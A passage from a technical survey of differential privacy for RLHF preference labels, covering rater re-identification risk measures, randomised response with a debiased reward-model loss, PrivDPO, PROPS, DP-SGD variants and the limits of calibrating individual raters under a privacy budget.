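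Preference labels are useless without item numbers. If the adversary might know who judged which item, each rater is hidden only among the n raters who judged the same item. With 25 labels per response pair, as in the preference data behind *Artificial Hivemind*, the e^ε / n limit on the chance of naming the rater is 11% at ε = 1. With five labels per pair, it is 54%, although the posterior formula gives a lower ceiling of 40%.

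Shuffling also protects the answers. If the pool is large enough, the shuffled collection satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy with a much smaller ε than each randomised label has on its own.

#### Calibrating before the shuffle

Calibration requires grouping labels by rater, which nobody can do once an intermediary has shuffled them. Sending each rater's labels as a batch would keep them together, but a batch of seven labels at ε = 1 each counts as one message at ε = 7. With 1,000 raters, the upper bound on the chance of naming the rater is then e^7 / 1,000, which is above 100% and so guarantees nothing.

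Calibration therefore has to happen first, preferably on the rater's device. Raj's shrinkage method needs the rater's scores, the reward model's predictions for the same responses, and a few averages for the whole population. The developer could send the predictions and averages to the device, which would estimate the constants and correct each new score. The device would then round the score, so that unusual decimals don't identify the rater, and randomise it before sending it to be shuffled. The constants would then affect only the randomiser's input, so the privacy guarantee would cover them too.

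In exchange, the developer gives up the ability to check that a device has corrected the scores properly, notice when a rater becomes careless, or apply a better calibration method later. It also needs a source for the population averages, such as a pilot in which raters agree to let the developer link their scores.

Choices between two responses have no offset to correct, but the developer may want to give consistent raters more weight. If a device attached a precise weight such as 0.837 to every label, that weight would effectively be an ID. A few broad weight classes would reveal less about who the rater is.

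### Measures built for this adversary

The parameter ε limits the effect of the single most revealing output, so it is a poor guide to how often an adversary succeeds on average. Researchers have proposed several measures of that average success rate.

Carey, Dick and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Re-identification Risk*, developed one at Google to assess systems that share short summaries of users' interests. They pick a user at random, show the adversary that user's summary, and calculate the chance of a correct guess. For raters, with i running over the raters and o over the possible outputs, the best achievable chance is

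(1 / n) × Σₒ maxᵢ P(o | i).

For each output, the formula uses the highest probability that any rater would produce it. Suppose 500 raters always choose A, another 500 always choose B, and each sends one label at ε = 1. That probability is 0.73 for both outputs, so the adversary's chance of success is 1.46 / 1,000, or about 0.15%. Without randomisation it would be 2 / 1,000, or 0.2%. A single choice between two responses can at most double the chance of naming the rater who made it, however unusual that rater is.

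Min-entropy leakage expresses the same comparison in bits. It is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the adversary's chance of success after seeing the output to the chance before. In the example, it is 0.55 bits with randomisation and 1 bit without. *Differential Privacy* (Alvim, Andrés and colleagues, 2011) proves that differential privacy limits this leakage whatever the adversary knows beforehand, but that low leakage does not guarantee differential privacy.

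Their limit shows what happens when labels accumulate. For k choices between two responses, each kept with probability p, the chance of success can rise by a factor of at most (2p)^k. For 1,000 equally likely raters, this gives:

| Linked labels | Ceiling for the most revealing output, ε = 1 | Average ceiling, ε = 1 | Average ceiling, no randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.15% | 0.2% |
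| 5 | 13% | 0.67% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 96% | 4.5% | 100% |
| 15 | 99.97% | 30% | 100% |

Ten unrandomised choices can form 1,024 patterns, enough to give each of 1,000 raters a different one. If every rater had a different pattern, an adversary who knew them all would always name the right rater. Randomising at ε = 1 reduces the adversary's success rate to less than 1 in 20, but a rater whose ten choices all stay unflipped could still be exposed.

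#### Bits of identity

*Toward Evaluating Re-identification Risks in the Local Privacy Model* (Murakami and Takahashi, 2020) proposes personal information entropy, the mutual information between the person and the report. It measures how many bits the report reveals, on average, about who sent it. Singling out one of 1,000 equally likely raters takes about 10 bits. In the example with 500 raters on each side, a label reveals 0.16 bits at ε = 1 and 1 bit without randomisation.

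If all n people are equally likely beforehand, the adversary's error is at least

1 − (bits revealed + 1) / log₂ n.

For one unrandomised label from 1,000 raters, this guarantees an error of at least 80%, although the true figure is 99.8%. Carey and colleagues point out that this kind of limit improves only with the logarithm of the number of people, while theirs improves in direct proportion to the number. But the bit count is easier to use over many reports. Murakami and Takahashi prove that, for randomised response, the limits on the bits revealed by each report add up, even when one person's true answers are correlated.

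They acknowledge that their measure is an average, so a guaranteed error of 99% could mean that everyone is fairly safe, or that the adversary always identifies the same 1% of people.

#### The two easiest people to tell apart

Bayes security uses a much less favourable case. In *Bayes Security*, Chatzikokolakis, Cherubin and colleagues (2020) divide the adversary's error after seeing the output by the error before, and take the lowest value over all priors. A value of 1 means the output reveals nothing, and 0 means that for some prior the adversary is never wrong after seeing the output. They prove that the lowest value always occurs when the adversary has narrowed the secret to the two possibilities that are easiest to tell apart and considers both equally likely.

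If one rater always chooses A and another always chooses B, seeing a label protected by randomised response at ε = 1 reduces the adversary's error in naming the rater from 50% to 27%, so the Bayes security is 0.54. Without randomisation, the Bayes security is 0. The size of the pool makes no difference.

Bayes security still averages over outputs, so a mechanism can score well even if it occasionally reveals the rater. The organiser described earlier, who publishes the true authorship in a random 2% of cases, would score 0.98.

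#### Naming everyone at once

Carey and colleagues show that matching a whole set of labels to a whole set of raters can be easier for an adversary than naming one rater at a time. In their example, each of two users sends a personal code half the time and a shared code the other half. An adversary who sees only one of the codes sent names its sender correctly 75% of the time. An adversary who sees both matches them to their senders correctly 87.5% of the time, because a personal code from either user identifies both.

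Swanberg and colleagues bound the total number of correct guesses, but their bound requires the secrets, here who gave each label, to be independent. If an adversary tries to name the rater behind each of 1,000 labels at ε = 1, and any rater could have given any label, the expected number of correct guesses is at most 2.7. If each rater gave exactly one label, learning who gave one label rules that person out for the rest, so the secrets are not independent.

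### Whether local privacy adds too much noise

Murakami and Takahashi argue that local differential privacy adds far more noise than necessary to stop people from being identified. They tested this on check-ins from the location-sharing app Foursquare, with about 1.4 million users and 10.5 million places. They used randomised reports to estimate how popular the 20 most visited places were.

Randomised response at ε = 10 reports the true place only 0.2% of the time because there are so many possible places. The estimates had a relative error of 1.05, so they were typically off by about as much as the true figures themselves. When the researchers instead chose the noise to keep the adversary's identification error above 92%, the relative error was 0.10.

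The difference arises because local privacy has to make every place look almost as plausible as every other, while preventing identification only requires making the users hard to tell apart, and thousands of them visit the same popular places. Carey and colleagues give a theoretical example of this difference. The first of n users always sends one code, the last always sends another, and the probability of sending each code changes in equal steps across the users between them. This arrangement does not satisfy local privacy for any finite ε, yet an adversary names a random user correctly at most 2 / n of the time.

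This argument applies much less to preference labels, which usually have two possible values instead of 10 million, though it still holds for single labels that nobody can link. Randomising at ε = 1 lowers the chance of naming one of 1,000 raters from 0.2% to 0.15% at most, while a developer needs 4.7 times as many labels for the same precision when the labels are evenly split. The noise does little to hide the rater, but it is worth adding if the answer itself is sensitive.

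The noise protects linked labels much more, as the drop from 100% to 4.5% for ten choices shows. Murakami and Takahashi also found that film-rating histories identified people about as well as a commercial fingerprint matcher does, if the adversary already had a copy of the ratings. A developer who needs long linked histories for calibration therefore can't rely on removing names to hide the raters.

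### Noise that changes nothing for the adversary

Another approach starts from what the adversary would do with the information. In *Bayesian Adversarial Privacy*, Bell, Johnston and colleagues (2026) choose a release procedure by weighing a statistician's expected loss against an adversary's. The statistician and the adversary each make the best decision they can from the same output.

In the main example, a medical study records whether a patient has a sensitive condition. The statistician wants to know whether the condition is absent from the population or affects half of it, and considers both equally likely. The patient therefore has the condition with probability one quarter. The adversary considers it ten times as bad to miss a real case as to make a false accusation, so without any data she assumes the patient has it.

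The study then releases the patient's result using randomised response. The adversary changes her mind only if a negative report makes a negative result more than ten times as likely as a positive one. The odds of a negative result start at 3 to 1, so the report must multiply them by more than 10/3, which requires a flip rate below 3/13, or about 23%. At any flip rate from there to 50%, she makes the same decision whether the report is positive or negative.

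The statistician does benefit from less noise in that range. With a flip rate of 50%, the report is useless and the statistician is wrong half the time. At 23%, which corresponds to ε = 1.2, the statistician is wrong 37% of the time, and the adversary's expected loss is the same as at 50%. A smaller ε would make the study less accurate without affecting this adversary.

The same thing can happen with raters. Suppose a manager would confront a rater only if more than 50% sure of having the right person. With one label and 1,000 equally likely raters, the manager can't be that sure at any ε below 6.9. An organiser who was certain of what the manager knows and intends could therefore leave the label almost unchanged.

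#### When the adversary knows something else

The weakness of this approach is that the organiser has to guess what the adversary knows and wants. If a shift rota lets the manager narrow the raters to five, any ε above 1.4 could let the manager pass the 50% threshold. At ε = 6.9, a single label could make the manager 99.6% sure.

Chatzikokolakis and colleagues warn that an analysis based on one prior will overestimate security if the real prior allows more leakage. In the medical example, the 23% flip rate makes no difference to an adversary who already assumes the patient has the condition. But an adversary who starts at even odds, and considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, would believe the report and be right 77% of the time.

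Bell and colleagues' best procedure for this example is even more vulnerable to a change of adversary. It lowers the statistician's error to 32.5% by hiding 30% of the positive results among the negative ones and releasing the other 70% with a signal that only positive results can produce. By their measure this does no harm, because the adversary would have assumed the condition anyway. But the signal would give an insurer proof if it needed it, and no finite ε bounds the leak.

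Bell and colleagues respond that no other use of the output can do more harm than that of the adversary in their model, as measured by the organiser's own prior and losses. This helps only if the organiser has the prior and losses right. They recommend including an adversary's actual prior or aims in the model whenever the organiser can identify them.

The factor e^ε applies whatever the adversary knew beforehand, but the resulting probability depends on that knowledge. In the scheme of gradually shifting codes that Carey and colleagues describe, an adversary choosing among 1,000 users is right at most 0.2% of the time. An adversary who learns that the sender was either the first user or the last can tell which from a single code. With randomisation at ε = 1, the same adversary could be at most 73% sure.

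## Randomising preference labels and correcting the reward model

In randomised response, a rater's device flips each choice with probability q = 1 / (1 + e^ε) before sending it to the developer, who trains a reward model on the resulting labels. Because q is public, the developer can correct for the flips on average without knowing which labels the device flipped. This correction doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, by the post-processing property.

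### Why flipped labels flatten the rewards

If raters follow the Bradley-Terry model and the true reward gap between responses A and B is Δ, the probability that the developer receives a report of A is

q + (1 − 2q) × σ(Δ).

A developer who ignores the flips chooses rewards that make σ(fitted gap) match this probability. At ε = 1, where the device flips 27% of labels, this gives:

| True gap | Raters who choose A | Reports of A | Gap learned without correction |
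|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 56% | 0.23 |
| 1 | 73% | 61% | 0.43 |
| 2 | 88% | 68% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 98% | 72% | 0.96 |

The learned gap cannot exceed ε. Even if every rater prefers A, the reports favour A by odds of only e^ε to 1, whose logarithm is ε.

Large gaps shrink proportionally more than small ones, so multiplying all the rewards by a constant doesn't restore the original gaps. The uneven shrinkage can also change the ranking. Take four responses to one prompt, where A is better than C by 5, B is better than D by 2, and D is better than C by 2. This makes A better than B by 1. If raters compare only the first three pairs, uncorrected training at ε = 1 places A 0.98 above C and B 1.47 above C, so it ranks B first.

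The size of the gaps between rewards also matters in the next stage, when the developer trains the language model to earn a high reward but penalises it for moving away from its starting point. If the gaps are too small, the penalty has too much influence and the model changes less than the raters' preferences justify.

### Deriving the debiased loss

Let Δ now be the gap that the reward model predicts. The ordinary loss is ℓ(A) = −log σ(Δ) for a label that favours A and ℓ(B) = −log σ(−Δ) for one that favours B. The developer needs a new loss L for the reported labels that equals the ordinary loss on the true labels when averaged over the flips:

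(1 − q) × L(A) + q × L(B) = ℓ(A)

(1 − q) × L(B) + q × L(A) = ℓ(B).

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − q and the second by q, then subtracting, removes L(B) and leaves

L(A) = [(1 − q) × ℓ(A) − q × ℓ(B)] / (1 − 2q).

This is the debiased loss. Chowdhury and colleagues use it without dividing by 1 − 2q, which doesn't change where its minimum lies. They note that a 2013 paper used a similar loss for ordinary classification with noisy labels.

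For preference labels the formula becomes much simpler. Since σ(−Δ) = e^(−Δ) × σ(Δ), the two ordinary losses differ by exactly Δ, and substituting ℓ(B) = ℓ(A) + Δ gives

L(A) = ℓ(A) − Δ / (e^ε − 1).

Correcting the ordinary loss only requires subtracting a multiple of the predicted gap in favour of the reported choice. The multiple is 1.54 at ε = 0.5, 0.58 at ε = 1 and 0.05 at ε = 3. This term makes the reward model follow each report more strongly than it would under the ordinary loss alone, which offsets the flattening.

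#### When the correction runs away

The drawback of the extra term is that the loss on a single report has no minimum. As the predicted gap grows, the ordinary loss levels off near 0 but the extra term keeps falling, so a flexible reward model could keep lowering its loss by widening the gap.

More labels per pair reduce this problem but don't remove it. If a pair has 25 labels, as in the preference data behind *Artificial Hivemind*, and 90% of people prefer A, about 68% of reports should favour A at ε = 1. But in 28% of such batches, at least 19 of the 25 reports favour A. The corrected share of people who prefer A is then above 100%, and the loss for that pair again has no minimum.

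Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this by limiting the size of the reward model's parameters. A developer could also cap the rewards or make only one pass through the data.

### How many more labels the developer needs

The cost of privacy shows up in how strongly each label pushes the predicted gap during training. When the model predicts no gap, a truthful label pushes it up or down by 1/2. A randomised label with the correction pushes it by

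1/2 + 1 / (e^ε − 1) = (1/2) / (1 − 2q).

The pushes are right on average, but each one is 1 / (1 − 2q) times as large, and so is its random error. Random error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so the developer needs 1 / (1 − 2q)² times as many labels. When opinions are evenly divided, this multiple matches Warner's formula, at about 17 for ε = 0.5 and 4.7 for ε = 1. The multiple is higher when labels are more predictable, such as 11 for ε = 1 when 90% of people agree.

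The public preference dataset Anthropic-HH contains about 161,000 comparisons. If their labels were randomised at ε = 1, they would carry roughly as much information as 34,000 truthful labels, and at ε = 0.5 as much as 9,700. Many developers could accept that loss, but a project with 5,000 labels would have the equivalent of only 300 truthful ones at ε = 0.5.

### What the theory guarantees

Chowdhury and colleagues prove that this cost is close to unavoidable. In their analysis, a response's reward is a weighted sum of d known features, such as the numbers in the last layer of a language model, and the developer estimates the weights from n labels. Without privacy, the error in the weights is of order √(d/n). With randomised response and the debiased loss, it is of order

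(e^ε + 1) / (e^ε − 1) × √(d/n).

The first factor equals 1 / (1 − 2q). They also prove that no locally private method can improve on this by more than a constant factor, as long as the features and weights are bounded. But that constant can be large, because it grows exponentially with the range of rewards the model allows.

With central privacy, a trusted party trains on the true labels and adds one random term to the loss for the whole dataset. This adds an error of order 1/(εn) to the ordinary error of order 1/√n. If the number of labels rises a hundredfold, the ordinary error falls by a factor of ten and the privacy error by a factor of a hundred, so central privacy adds almost nothing to the total error in a large dataset. Local privacy at ε = 1 makes the error about 2.2 times as large, however many labels the developer collects. For central privacy, the upper and lower bounds on the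 error depend on n and ε in the same way but differ by a factor of about d.

The errors in the paper's simulations follow the same order. With 1,000 to 10,000 artificial labels and ε between 0.1 and 1, the non-private estimate had the smallest error, followed by the centrally private estimate and then the locally private one.

#### Why plain maximum likelihood has a threshold

A more obvious way to correct for the flips is maximum likelihood. The developer knows the probability of each report, q + (1 − 2q) × σ(Δ), and can choose the rewards that make the actual reports most probable. This also gives the right answer with enough data.

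Chowdhury and colleagues could guarantee the corrected reward model's accuracy only when ε exceeds 2LB, the largest reward gap that the model can express. Here L limits the size of the features and B the size of the weights. If the model allows gaps of up to 4, the guarantee requires ε above 4, where randomisation flips fewer than 2% of labels.

The difficulty is that the proof needs a loss that curves upwards everywhere, and this loss flattens out as it approaches a limit. Any report has a probability of at least q, so the loss on a report that contradicts the model's prediction can never exceed −log q, which is 1.3 at ε = 1. The debiased loss curves upwards everywhere at every ε, because it differs from the ordinary loss only by a straight line, which doesn't change the curvature.

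The threshold seems to come from the proof rather than from maximum likelihood itself. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* bounds the error of the same kind of maximum likelihood for every ε above 0. The flat shape can even be an advantage, because it limits the influence of any single report, whereas the debiased loss does not.

#### From reward error to model quality

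A developer ultimately cares about the language model, not the reward model's weights. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* measures quality as expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For n randomised labels from a fixed dataset, the trained model falls short of the best possible model by an amount of order

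1 / ((e^ε − 1)² × n)

when ε is at most 1, and the paper proves a matching lower bound.

Earlier results for local privacy, which measured reward without the penalty, gave a shortfall of order 1 / ((e^ε − 1) × √n). The newer bound falls faster as n grows because the penalty makes the best model change smoothly with the rewards, so the shortfall depends on the square of the reward error. Without a penalty, a tiny error can switch the model to a different response. Because the two bounds apply to different objectives, the newer one doesn't show that privacy now requires fewer labels. Halving a small ε still requires about four times as many labels for the same shortfall.

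The bound for a fixed dataset also assumes that the data cover the responses a good model would give. Collecting labels while the model trains removes that assumption. The total shortfall over T rounds grows only with the logarithm of T, again divided by (e^ε − 1)². However, the algorithm that achieves this is too slow for large models, so the paper's experiments use only fixed data.

The experiments used 38,821 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model. The model's win rate was 53.8% before preference training. After training, it was 53.0% at ε = 0.1, 55.4% at ε = 0.5 and 60.7% at ε = 2. By the sample-cost formula, the 38,821 labels at ε = 0.1 were equivalent to about 97 truthful ones, so the lack of improvement at that setting is unsurprising.

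Ordinary direct preference optimisation (DPO) without privacy reached 70.4%. Comparing the private model with this result overstates how much privacy reduces performance at ε = 2, because the private model also used a different training procedure with a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the rewards. It would be fairer to compare it with a model trained by the same procedure on the true labels.

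### PrivDPO

Jiang and colleagues developed PrivDPO, a private version of DPO. DPO treats a response's reward as a constant β times the logarithm of the ratio between the response's current probability and its probability at the start of training.

For each pair, let ψ be the probability that the current model, read as a Bradley-Terry model, assigns to the response the rater rejected. A training step moves the model in proportion to ψ, in a direction v that raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. If the rater had chosen the other response, the step would use the same v, but with ψ − 1 in place of ψ. The step therefore reveals the label only through the coefficient of v.

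PrivDPO replaces ψ with one of two values:

- ψ + 1 / (e^ε − 1), with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 1)
- ψ − 1 − 1 / (e^ε − 1), with probability 1 / (e^ε + 1).

The probability-weighted average of the two is ψ, so the steps are correct on average. The developer multiplies each pair's loss by a random weight, which works in ordinary training software and adds hardly any time.

#### The same updates as flipped labels

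Randomised response and the debiased loss together produce exactly these two values, as the following algebra shows. Jiang and colleagues don't make this connection.

For a reported choice with predicted gap Δ, the debiased loss is −log σ(Δ) − Δ / (e^ε − 1). Its slope with respect to Δ is −(σ(−Δ) + 1 / (e^ε − 1)).

The device keeps the true label with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 1). When it does, σ(−Δ) is ψ, and the step in the direction v has size ψ + 1 / (e^ε − 1), which is PrivDPO's first value.

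Otherwise the device flips the label. The predicted gap changes sign, so σ(−Δ) becomes 1 − ψ, and the step has size 1 − ψ + 1 / (e^ε − 1) in the direction opposite to v. Measured along v, the step is ψ − 1 − 1 / (e^ε − 1), which is PrivDPO's second value, with the same probability.

Jiang and colleagues write that post-processing flipped labels isn't enough to remove the bias in DPO, and that this requires a method that, like theirs, uses the structure of DPO's loss. The algebra shows that a developer who never sees the true labels can get the same updates by subtracting one term from the loss.

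#### What the experiments measured

Jiang and colleagues compared PrivDPO with randomised response followed by ordinary DPO. They also tried two general methods for randomising numbers, which add more noise because they allow for any value in a range, although a label can take only two. None of these baselines used the debiased loss, so the comparison with randomised response shows how much correcting for the flips helps, not whether PrivDPO's noise is better than flipping labels.

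The experiments tested three models of about 3 billion parameters on three datasets: Anthropic-HH, TL;DR (Reddit summaries), and UltraFeedback, whose labels come from AI feedback. The results below are for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at ε = 1. Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the model gives the preferred response the higher reward, and the margin is the preferred response's reward minus the other's, averaged over pairs.

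| Dataset | Accuracy: uncorrected / PrivDPO / no privacy | Margin: uncorrected / PrivDPO / no privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 60.3% / 63.6% / 64.8% | 0.11 / 0.32 / 0.39 |
| TL;DR | 66.2% / 67.1% / 67.5% | 0.15 / 0.40 / 0.50 |
| UltraFeedback | 70.4% / 70.8% / 71.8% | 0.22 / 0.54 / 0.68 |

PrivDPO more than doubles the margin, which Jiang and colleagues treat as the most important measure. Flattening is a loss of margin, so the correction was bound to increase it. PrivDPO improves accuracy much less, by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points.

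The larger margins led to better writing. At ε = 0.5, GPT-4.1 preferred this model's responses after PrivDPO to its responses after uncorrected training in 59% to 70% of comparisons, depending on the dataset, and to the non-private model's responses in 43% to 49%. The correction also seems to matter more for larger models. On Anthropic-HH at ε = 0.5, it raised accuracy from 58.6% to 59.4% for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and from 55.5% to 65.2% for the 32-billion-parameter version. Most of these figures come from a single training run, so small differences between them mean little.

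Jiang and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could recover the training labels by checking which response in each pair had gained more reward. After ordinary DPO, the attacker's accuracy improved by 7 to 10 percentage points more on training pairs than on unseen pairs. At ε = 0.5, this difference was below 1 point for both PrivDPO and uncorrected randomised response. The equivalence predicts this result, since both methods hide the labels with the same random flips.

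#### Flipping once or at every pass

PrivDPO draws new noise every time it processes a pair, so the developer has to keep the true labels, and the privacy losses from each pass add up. Jiang and colleagues made only one pass in each experiment. If the rater's device instead flips the label once, the developer doesn't hold the true label and can make any number of passes at the same total ε.

Flipping once also preserves more information. Suppose the developer wants five passes and a total ε of 1. With fresh noise, each pass gets ε = 0.2. Even after averaging over the five passes, the developer needs about 21 times as many labels as without privacy. A single flip at ε = 1 requires only 4.7 times as many.

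A reward model trained for several passes over the same randomised labels can memorise the false ones. The debiased loss makes this more likely because it keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' rewards grows. A developer who makes several passes should watch the loss on held-out reports or cap the rewards.

#### A leak before preference training

Developers often prepare a model for DPO by training it to imitate the preferred responses, which reveals the labels before the private stage begins. Jiang and colleagues avoid this leak by training the model to imitate both responses in each pair equally, so this stage doesn't use the labels. If the device has already randomised the labels, the developer could also train the model to imitate the responses marked as preferred in the randomised labels, without any further loss of privacy.

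### Letting the model relabel the data

Another way to cope with flipped labels is to replace them with better guesses. *PROPS* (Teku, Tian and colleagues, 2025) splits a dataset of flipped labels in half and trains a first model on one half. That model predicts the labels in the other half. *PROPS* then combines each prediction with the rater's report and trains a second model on the results.

Combining them requires the first model's error rate, which the developer can't observe directly. Teku and colleagues estimate it from how often the predictions disagree with the reports:

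model's error rate = (disagreement rate − q) / (1 − 2q).

At ε = 0.5, for example, the device flips 38% of labels. If the model disagrees with 45% of the reported labels, it disagrees with about 30% of the original ones.

The method then weights each source by the logarithm of its odds of being right and takes the label with the greater total weight. With only two sources, this means using the label from the source with the lower error rate whenever they disagree. Each error rate is a single figure for the whole batch, so the method chooses the same source every time. The second model therefore trains either entirely on the first model's predictions or entirely on the flipped labels.

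At ε = 0.1, the device flips 47.5% of labels, so the predictions replace the reports when the first model is right more than 52.5% of the time. At ε = 1, the model has to be right more than 73% of the time, which is higher than any accuracy in the table of PrivDPO results.

A lower error rate doesn't necessarily make the predictions better training data. The device's flips are random and occur at a known rate, so the debiased loss can average them out. But a model tends to repeat its mistakes on similar prompts. If the first model wrongly favours longer responses, the second will learn the same habit however many pairs it sees. The theory in *PROPS* assumes that the model's errors are as random as the flips. Teku and colleagues checked that their estimate of the error rate was close to the true rate, but this doesn't show that the errors are unrelated to the content of the responses.

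Their experiments used Pythia-1B and two versions of GPT-2, all small by current standards. GPT-4 compared responses from models trained with *PROPS* against those from models trained directly on flipped labels, at ε = 0.1, 0.5 and 1 on two datasets. The share of wins and ties for *PROPS* ranged from 46% to 86% and exceeded 50% in 16 of 18 comparisons. Because this share includes all ties, a result just above 50% could still mean that *PROPS* lost more often than it won. Teku and colleagues describe the baseline only as training on the flipped labels, so its lack of a correction for the flips may account for part of the advantage. Adding a third stage made the results worse at ε = 0.5 and 1 and slightly better at ε = 2.

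### Labels with more than two options

When a rater picks the best of K responses or chooses a point on a scale, randomised response works as it did for raters' names, with K options in place of n names. At ε = 1, the device reports the true choice 48% of the time with four options, compared with 73% with two. Chowdhury and colleagues extend their correction to this case, and the factor in the error bound rises from 2.2 for two options to 3.3 for four.

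Qi, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, apply this kind of randomised response to the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about politics, religion and social norms. They took 94 questions, used the median answer to each as its label, and had a language model rewrite every question 20 times. They then trained models to predict the label from the question. They measured error as the average distance between the predicted and actual labels, as a fraction of the scale.

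With Qwen3.5-9B, the error was 0.0917 without privacy and 0.0891 with randomised response at ε = 16. At that setting, the device would almost certainly flip none of the 1,500 training labels. Qi and colleagues calculate that fewer than one flip is likely even at ε = 9. The two results therefore come from practically the same labels, and the small difference doesn't show whether noise helps.

In a second, more informative test, Qi and colleagues trained a model on sampled answers to multiple-choice questions from Global OpinionQA, a collection of opinion data from many countries. They scored how closely the distribution of the model's answers matched that of people's answers, with 1 meaning the two were the same. The model scored 0.686 before training and 0.843 after training without privacy. After training with randomised response, it scored 0.748 at ε = 1, a gain about 40% as large as the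 one without privacy, and 0.836 at ε = 5.

In the survey experiment, randomised response protects the median answer of a whole group, not any one respondent's answer. The protection is also weaker than the stated ε suggests. Each of the 20 versions of a question carries the same median and gets its own random flip, so the total privacy loss for that median can reach 20ε. Qi and colleagues also tested the exponential mechanism, which picks a label at random but favours those that more respondents chose. They set its noise by how much one respondent's answer can change the result. They found randomised response more accurate, but they were comparing a method that protects a group's median with one that protects each person's answer.

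### Protecting the prompt and responses too

All the methods so far leave the text of each record exposed. To protect a user who writes a sensitive prompt, a developer can use differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). This method limits how far any one record can move the model in a training step, then adds random noise to the step.

Applying DP-SGD directly to a large language model works poorly. When Jiang and colleagues used it with DPO on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at ε = 16, accuracy on Anthropic-HH reached only 55%, compared with 64% without privacy, and training took six times as long. But DP-SGD hides the prompt and both responses as well as the label, so these results don't make it a worse method than PrivDPO. The same caveat applies to *PROPS*, which also did better than DP-SGD in its own tests.

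Cho and Sun explain that part of the difficulty is that one record can produce an enormous training step if the model gives a response a very low probability. The developer has to shrink such steps before adding noise, and shrinking them distorts the training. With a simple reward model that computes the reward as a weighted sum of bounded features, no record can produce a step above a fixed size, so the developer rarely has to shrink one.

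They therefore use DP-SGD only for the reward model. To answer a prompt, the original language model writes several responses and the private reward model picks the best. The language model never trains on the protected records, so this second stage adds no privacy loss. A noisy reward model can still pick a poor response, but it can't make the language model write worse ones.

In Cho and Sun's theory, privacy adds a separate term to the ordinary statistical error, as in the central model of Chowdhury and colleagues. In tests with Gemma-2B-IT on Anthropic-HH, their method did better than existing private methods at every ε they tried. However, picking from several responses takes more computation for every answer, and the result can't be better than the best response the original model generates.

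Developers can also generate artificial preference data with a differentially private procedure and train on that. They can then reuse or share the data without further privacy loss. Jiang and colleagues mention two earlier methods of this kind, one for instruction-following tasks and one for training across many users' devices. They consider these methods complementary to PrivDPO, because the privacy comes from generating the data and not from the training.

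### The correction leaves raters' habits in place

Neither the debiased loss nor any of the methods tested here calibrates individual raters. Chowdhury and colleagues, Cho and Sun, and the work on KL-regularised training all assume one reward function for everybody. PrivDPO and *PROPS* treat a label the same way regardless of who gave it, and Qi and colleagues combine the respondents' answers before training begins.

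The debiased loss corrects only for the noise that the device adds. In the earlier example where half of the raters picked at random, a true reward gap of 2 shrank to 0.8. With randomised response at ε = 1, uncorrected training would shrink it to 0.36, and the debiased loss would only bring it back to 0.8.

Recovering the rest requires knowing which raters were careless. The developer could estimate this from flipped labels if a pseudonym linked each rater's reports, since the flips lower everyone's apparent consistency by a known amount. But linking the reports weakens the protection the flips provide.

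## Calibrating raters when all their labels must be protected

Calibration requires a good description of each rater, but rater-level privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one. Correcting a reward model for flipped labels is easier because the debiased loss only has to be right on average, and the errors cancel out over thousands of labels. A single rater gives far fewer labels, and each one uses some of that rater's privacy budget.

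### Telling a careful rater from a careless one

Take two raters who judge pairs of responses for which the organiser already knows the better one. The careful rater is right 80% of the time and the careless rater 60%. Their devices apply randomised response at ε = 1, which flips 27% of labels, so the share of correct reports is

0.27 + 0.46 × true accuracy.

This gives 64% for the careful rater and 55% for the careless one, so a gap of 20 percentage points shrinks to about 9.

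With truthful labels, the organiser needs about 40 test items per rater for the expected gap to be twice its standard error. With labels flipped at ε = 1 each, the organiser needs about 224. By simple addition, each rater's total is then ε = 224, which is no protection. Adding less noise to each label reduces the total at first, because the organiser needs fewer labels. At ε = 2.4 per label, 62 test items are enough and the total is about 149, but no setting gets it much lower.

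The organiser can undo the shrinkage in measured accuracy, but not the extra noise. In *Inferring Ground Truth From Crowdsourced Data Under Local Attribute Differential Privacy*, Wang and Xu adapt the Dawid-Skene method to answers that each worker's device has flipped at random. The server runs the usual alternating estimates on the reported answers, keeping every accuracy estimate slightly away from 0 and 1, where the procedure could get stuck. It then corrects each worker's accuracy with Warner's formula for recovering a true share from randomised answers. At ε = 1, the formula turns 64% back into 80%, but it also multiplies the random error by 2.2.

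Wang and Xu apply this formula only to the final estimates of accuracy. While the server is inferring the right answers, it weights each report by the uncorrected estimate. This is the right choice because the device may have flipped the report. Odds of 4 to 1 would be correct for the careful rater's own judgement, but the odds for the report should be only about 1.8 to 1.

Under certain assumptions, including a good starting point, their theory shows that the share of wrong answers the server infers is at most e^(−nv), where n is the number of raters and v measures how accurate their reports are on average. Randomly flipping labels at ε = 1 reduces v to 21% of its original value, so the organiser needs 4.7 times as many raters for the same bound, but hiring them doesn't increase anyone's privacy loss.

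The error in estimating the accuracy of a rater who gives m labels is at most of order √(log m / m) / ε, and only that rater's own labels reduce it. This ε protects a single label. Wang and Xu note that the privacy loss across all of a rater's labels is mε. If the rater's total must stay at ε, each label gets ε/m and the bound becomes √(m log m) / ε, which grows with every label the rater adds.

### Dividing a fixed ε among many labels

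At a small ε, a randomised label carries about ε²/4 as much information as a truthful one. A rater who gives m labels under a total of ε has ε/m for each, so together they are worth about

m × (ε/m)² / 4 = ε² / (4m)

truthful labels. At a total of ε = 1, ten labels are worth 0.025 of a truthful label and 100 labels are worth 0.0025. A single label at ε = 1 is worth 0.21. The organiser therefore gets the most information from a rater who gives one label, which is far too little to estimate that rater's habits.

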